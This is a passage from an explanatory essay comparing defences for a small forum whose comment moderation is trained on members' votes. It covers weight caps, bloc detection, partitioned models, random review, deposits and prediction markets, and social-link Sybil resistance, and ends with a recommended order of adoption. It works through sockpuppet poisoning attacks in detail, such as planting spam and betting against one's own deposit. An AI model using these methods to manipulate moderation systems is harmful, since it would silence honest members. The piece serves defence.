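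Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee only partly covers planted comments. Their definition compares a model trained on the original table with one trained on a table in which the attacker has rewritten some columns. The rows and the labels stay the same. So the guarantee limits the effect of the sockpuppets' votes on planted comments, compared with a forum that received the same comments without those votes, but it doesn't limit the effect of the comments themselves.

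Every planted comment adds a row labelled "hide" to the training data of all 11 models, including those with no sockpuppets. In the example, planting 40 comments raises the prior odds of hiding from 1:15 (10 hidden, 150 shown) to 1:3. If the moderator hid 141 planted comments, the prior would pass 50%, and the six models without an upvoter would all vote to hide the target, even if the attacker cast no votes. This attack would be clumsy because the forum would also hide most other comments with few votes, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

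An extension by Hammoudeh and Lowd handles attackers who falsify labels by giving each model only some of the labels. A planted comment is a new row with a correct label, so that extension doesn't cover it either. An older method splits the rows among models and tolerates a limited number of added rows, but it assumes that nobody tampers with the item the model classifies, which sockpuppets do when they vote on the target.

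The partition reduces accuracy for honest members. In a test on house prices, Hammoudeh and Lowd counted a prediction as correct if it came within 15% of the true price. Raising the median guarantee from one altered feature to three lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 65.5%.

The loss could be worse on a small forum. Suppose a spam comment has five honest downvotes, each favouring spam by 4 to 1. A single naive Bayes model would hide it with 99.7% confidence. With 11 models, at most five contain a downvoter. The other six fall back on the 25% prior probability of spam, so the comment stays up by six votes to five. The forum could let models without votes abstain, but the majority for hiding the comment would then be only five to nil, and three sockpuppets in the right models could overturn it.

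### Reading a sample of hidden comments

No defence so far tells the moderator that something has gone wrong. For that, somebody has to read comments the forum has already hidden. If the moderator reviews a random share s of them, the chance of catching at least one of 20 wrongful hides is

1 − (1 − s)²⁰

At a 5% review rate, the moderator has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 and would find one on average. At a 20% rate, the chance rises to 99% and the average to four.

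An attacker can lower the risk of being caught by hiding fewer comments. At random review rates of 5% and 20%, the chances of catching the attack are 14% and 49% with three targets, but only 5% and 20% with one. Random review therefore gives little protection to someone who loses a single important comment.

If the forum responds to a catch only by restoring the comment and retraining naive Bayes, the three sockpuppets are hardly weaker. After four corrections, each of their downvotes is still worth about 24 to 1, and they can still bring another target with five upvotes to 82%. The moderator should also look up who voted on the restored comment and what else those accounts downvoted, which can lead to the other 19 targets and the planted comments.

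The forum can also send the moderator every hidden comment that has a positive ordinary score. There should be few of these, and the target would be one of them, with five upvotes and three downvotes. Reading them all would catch this attack every time, but it would miss an attack on a new comment that nobody has upvoted yet.

Review does no harm to honest commenters and helps anyone whose comment the model hid by mistake, but it adds work for the moderator. At the 20% rate, the moderator of a forum that hides 200 comments a week would have 40 to read, and more if an attacker plants spam.

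### Deposits and bets

Planted comments are useful to an attacker because they cost almost nothing to post. In *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, Buterin (2015) first proposed that email senders put down a deposit. The recipient can destroy the deposit if the message is spam; otherwise the sender gets it back. The recipient gains nothing by destroying it, so ordinary senders should rarely lose money.

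Buterin's design for a forum like Reddit turns votes into bets. An upvote is a bet that a panel of moderators would call the comment good, and a downvote is a bet that they wouldn't. Commenters must place the first bet by staking money on their own comment. For about 99% of comments, the bets only affect how prominently the site shows the comment. The other 1% go to the panel, whose verdict decides who gets paid. Buterin considered the forced first bet and the refundable deposit essentially equivalent.

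Dai's December 2016 post suggested combining this with Christiano's model. Members would still vote to express their opinions, and could also bet on the moderator's decisions. The model would set the opening odds, people would bet against it where they saw a mistake, and moderators would review the comments with the most disagreement. Christiano replied that an algorithm could bet in the market like anyone else. He thought the deposit fixed the security problem, whereas the market might only reduce it.

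He seems to be right about the market. At a 1% review rate, a sockpuppet that bets 50 cents against a good comment loses at most half a cent on average. A 50-cent deposit on each of the 40 planted comments costs the attacker $20, because the moderator is sure to hide them.

The effect of a deposit depends, though, on who can win it. *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, a later write-up by Buterin, suggests that a forum could make authors stake about $0.50 on their own posts. (A DAO is an organisation that makes decisions through rules written in software.) A reader asked whether spammers could profit by betting against their own spam. Buterin answered that people who bet against a post win money only if somebody else has bet in its favour. But the author's forced stake is a bet in the post's favour, so the attacker's sockpuppets could win it back. If three sockpuppets and one honest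 member bet equal amounts against a planted comment, the attacker recovers three quarters of the stake.

A forum can close this loophole by keeping the forfeited deposits itself. It should also confiscate a deposit only after a moderator has read the comment. Otherwise, a successful attack would both hide the targeted comment and fine its author.

Deposits don't affect an attacker who votes on other people's spam. Such votes are enough to train sockpuppets against naive Bayes, but they are much less useful against a jointly fitted model.

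A commenter on Dai's post raised the main objection, that a forum requiring deposits would get very few contributions. This seems close to decisive for a small forum, because even someone who expects to get 50 cents back has to set up a payment before correcting a stranger's mistake. Christiano thought the price could be lower for friends of trusted members, which would help regulars more than newcomers. Another participant suggested that, instead of paying, authors predict how another member would judge two recent posts. Forty planted comments would then require 80 predictions. That was a reasonable obstacle in 2016, but a language model can now make that many predictions in minutes.

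Another commenter complained that a market made the site needlessly complicated. Christiano expected most members never to see it, since a few bettors and algorithms could read ordinary votes and place the bets. A developer who tried the later design on the subreddit r/ethtrader expected most bets against posts to go unopposed because the posts were plain spam, so the bettors would pay transaction fees and win nothing. In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, Buterin himself recommended such markets only for clear spam, scams and the like, because on subjective questions a forum should ask members what they think, not what they expect a moderator to think.

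### Making accounts scarce

A defence that forces the attacker to use more accounts is stronger when each account costs more. A phone plan for a Community Notes account costs $3 a month, so the attacker would pay $6 a month for the two accounts in the undefended example and $18 for the six needed under the weight cap. Neither amount would stop a determined person, but each further account adds $3 a month.

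Yu and colleagues list the drawbacks of the usual checks. Asking for a passport or a credit card raises privacy concerns and scares people away. Text-message checks fail if the attacker can get cheap phone accounts. An attacker can repost a sign-up puzzle on another website and have that site's visitors solve it. Fees undermine the openness that made voting sites popular.

Social links are harder to buy in bulk. SumUp, a system that Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed for sites such as Digg, counts votes by passing them along a network of people who vouch for each other:

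1. A trusted member, the vote collector, hands out a limited number of tickets, which spread outward through the network.
2. Each link can carry as many votes as the tickets that crossed it, plus one. Links beyond the reach of the tickets can carry one vote each.
3. The system counts a vote only if it can find a path back to the collector with room left on every link.

In SumUp, sockpuppets can vouch for each other without limit, but their votes have to cross a link to an honest person to count. With high probability, the number of fake votes counted is therefore no more than the number of those links. In tests on social networks from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp still collected over 90% of honest votes.

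If one honest member has vouched for the attacker, the target stays at 3.7% however many sockpuppets vote through that link. With two links, it rises to 82%. SumUp also reduces the capacity of links that carry bad votes, but never rewards good ones. Tran and colleagues chose this so that attackers couldn't easily gain power by voting correctly on items they don't care about, which is what sockpuppets do with planted comments. The influence limiter gives credit for those votes.

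The problem is that few people vote on any one item. Yu and colleagues put the share of honest users who vote on a given item at about 1% or 0.1%. On a forum of 1,000 members with ten friends each, an attacker who takes over one member's account gets ten links. That is enough to match the ten honest votes on a comment that 1% of members have rated, and the target comment has only five.

Fake accounts may also befriend real people more easily than these systems assume. *SybilFuse* (2018) calls the systems' use on real networks controversial and cites evidence that this assumption didn't hold on the Chinese network RenRen. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) describes an alternative, VoteTrust, in which voting power spreads from trusted members and the system ignores accounts that receive very little. Raising that cut-off discards more honest votes, probably starting with those of newcomers who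 don't know anyone yet.

Another approach accepts some fake voters and makes change harder. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on how large a supermajority a community needs to stop fake voters from overturning the status quo against the will of real ones. If the status quo is that a comment stays up, such a rule protects the targeted comment. But real voters can be sure of getting the outcome they want only while fake ones make up no more than a third of the electorate, and three sockpuppets among eight voters exceed that share. A forum using this rule could therefore protect good comments but lose the ability to remove bad ones.

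### The results side by side

| Defence | Result on the example | Attacker's answer | Cost to honest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% with two accounts | Not needed | None |
| Upvotes never count towards hiding | 3.7% with one upvoter and one downvoter | Two downvoters, 82% | Lost information from members with opposite tastes |
| Cap of 4 to 1 | 57% with six accounts | More accounts, or earlier votes | Reliable members count for less |
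| Blocs count once | 3.7% for any number of accounts | Separate planted comments, 96% with three accounts | Honest agreement counts for less |
| Eleven models | Target survives any five accounts | Sockpuppets in six models, or far more spam | Bad comments with few downvotes stay up |
| Review of hidden comments | 64% or 99% chance of catching one of 20 hides, at 5% or 20% review | Hide fewer comments | Moderator's time |
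| 50-cent deposit | $20 for 40 planted comments | Vote on other people's spam | Fewer people comment |
| Social links | 3.7% behind one link | A second link, 82% | Newcomers without friends lose their vote |

### An order of adoption for a small forum

A small forum has one or two moderators, perhaps a hundred regular voters and no money for research. The following order suits such a forum, though nobody has tested the combination on a live site.

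1. **Read the hidden comments.** The moderator should read at least a fifth of them at random, plus every hidden comment with a positive score. If the forum hides only a few comments a day, the moderator can read them all. This comes first because it works however the attacker trained the model, and because the model can't learn from a wrongful hide that nobody discovers.

2. **Limit the weights to between 0 and 1.39.** In a jointly fitted model this takes a line or two of code and asks nothing of members. The up-down-up trio drops to about 0.1% even under naive Bayes, and an attacker who switches to downvotes needs six accounts where two used to be enough. Once the forum has several hundred moderator decisions, it could let proven members rise above the cap, as the influence limiter does, but it should then keep a close watch on credit earned from comments that nobody else rated.

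3. **List suspicious blocs for the moderator.** The software can look for accounts that downvoted the same hidden comments when hardly anyone else did. It should report them without discounting their votes automatically, because five friends with similar tastes can look much like five sockpuppets. A person can check registration dates and read what the accounts have written.

4. **Make accounts harder to get if the list turns up real attacks.** A moderator could approve each newcomer's first comment before their votes count. This delays honest newcomers, so there is little reason to do it before somebody is abusing the forum. If the trouble continues, the forum could ask randomly chosen members to rate comments, as X now does, as long as enough of them answer.

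Partitioned models can wait until the forum is much larger, since splitting a hundred voters among 11 models leaves about nine in each. SumUp needs a record of who trusts whom, which most comment forums don't have. Deposits are a last resort for a forum that already has so many planted comments that it would otherwise have to close to newcomers.
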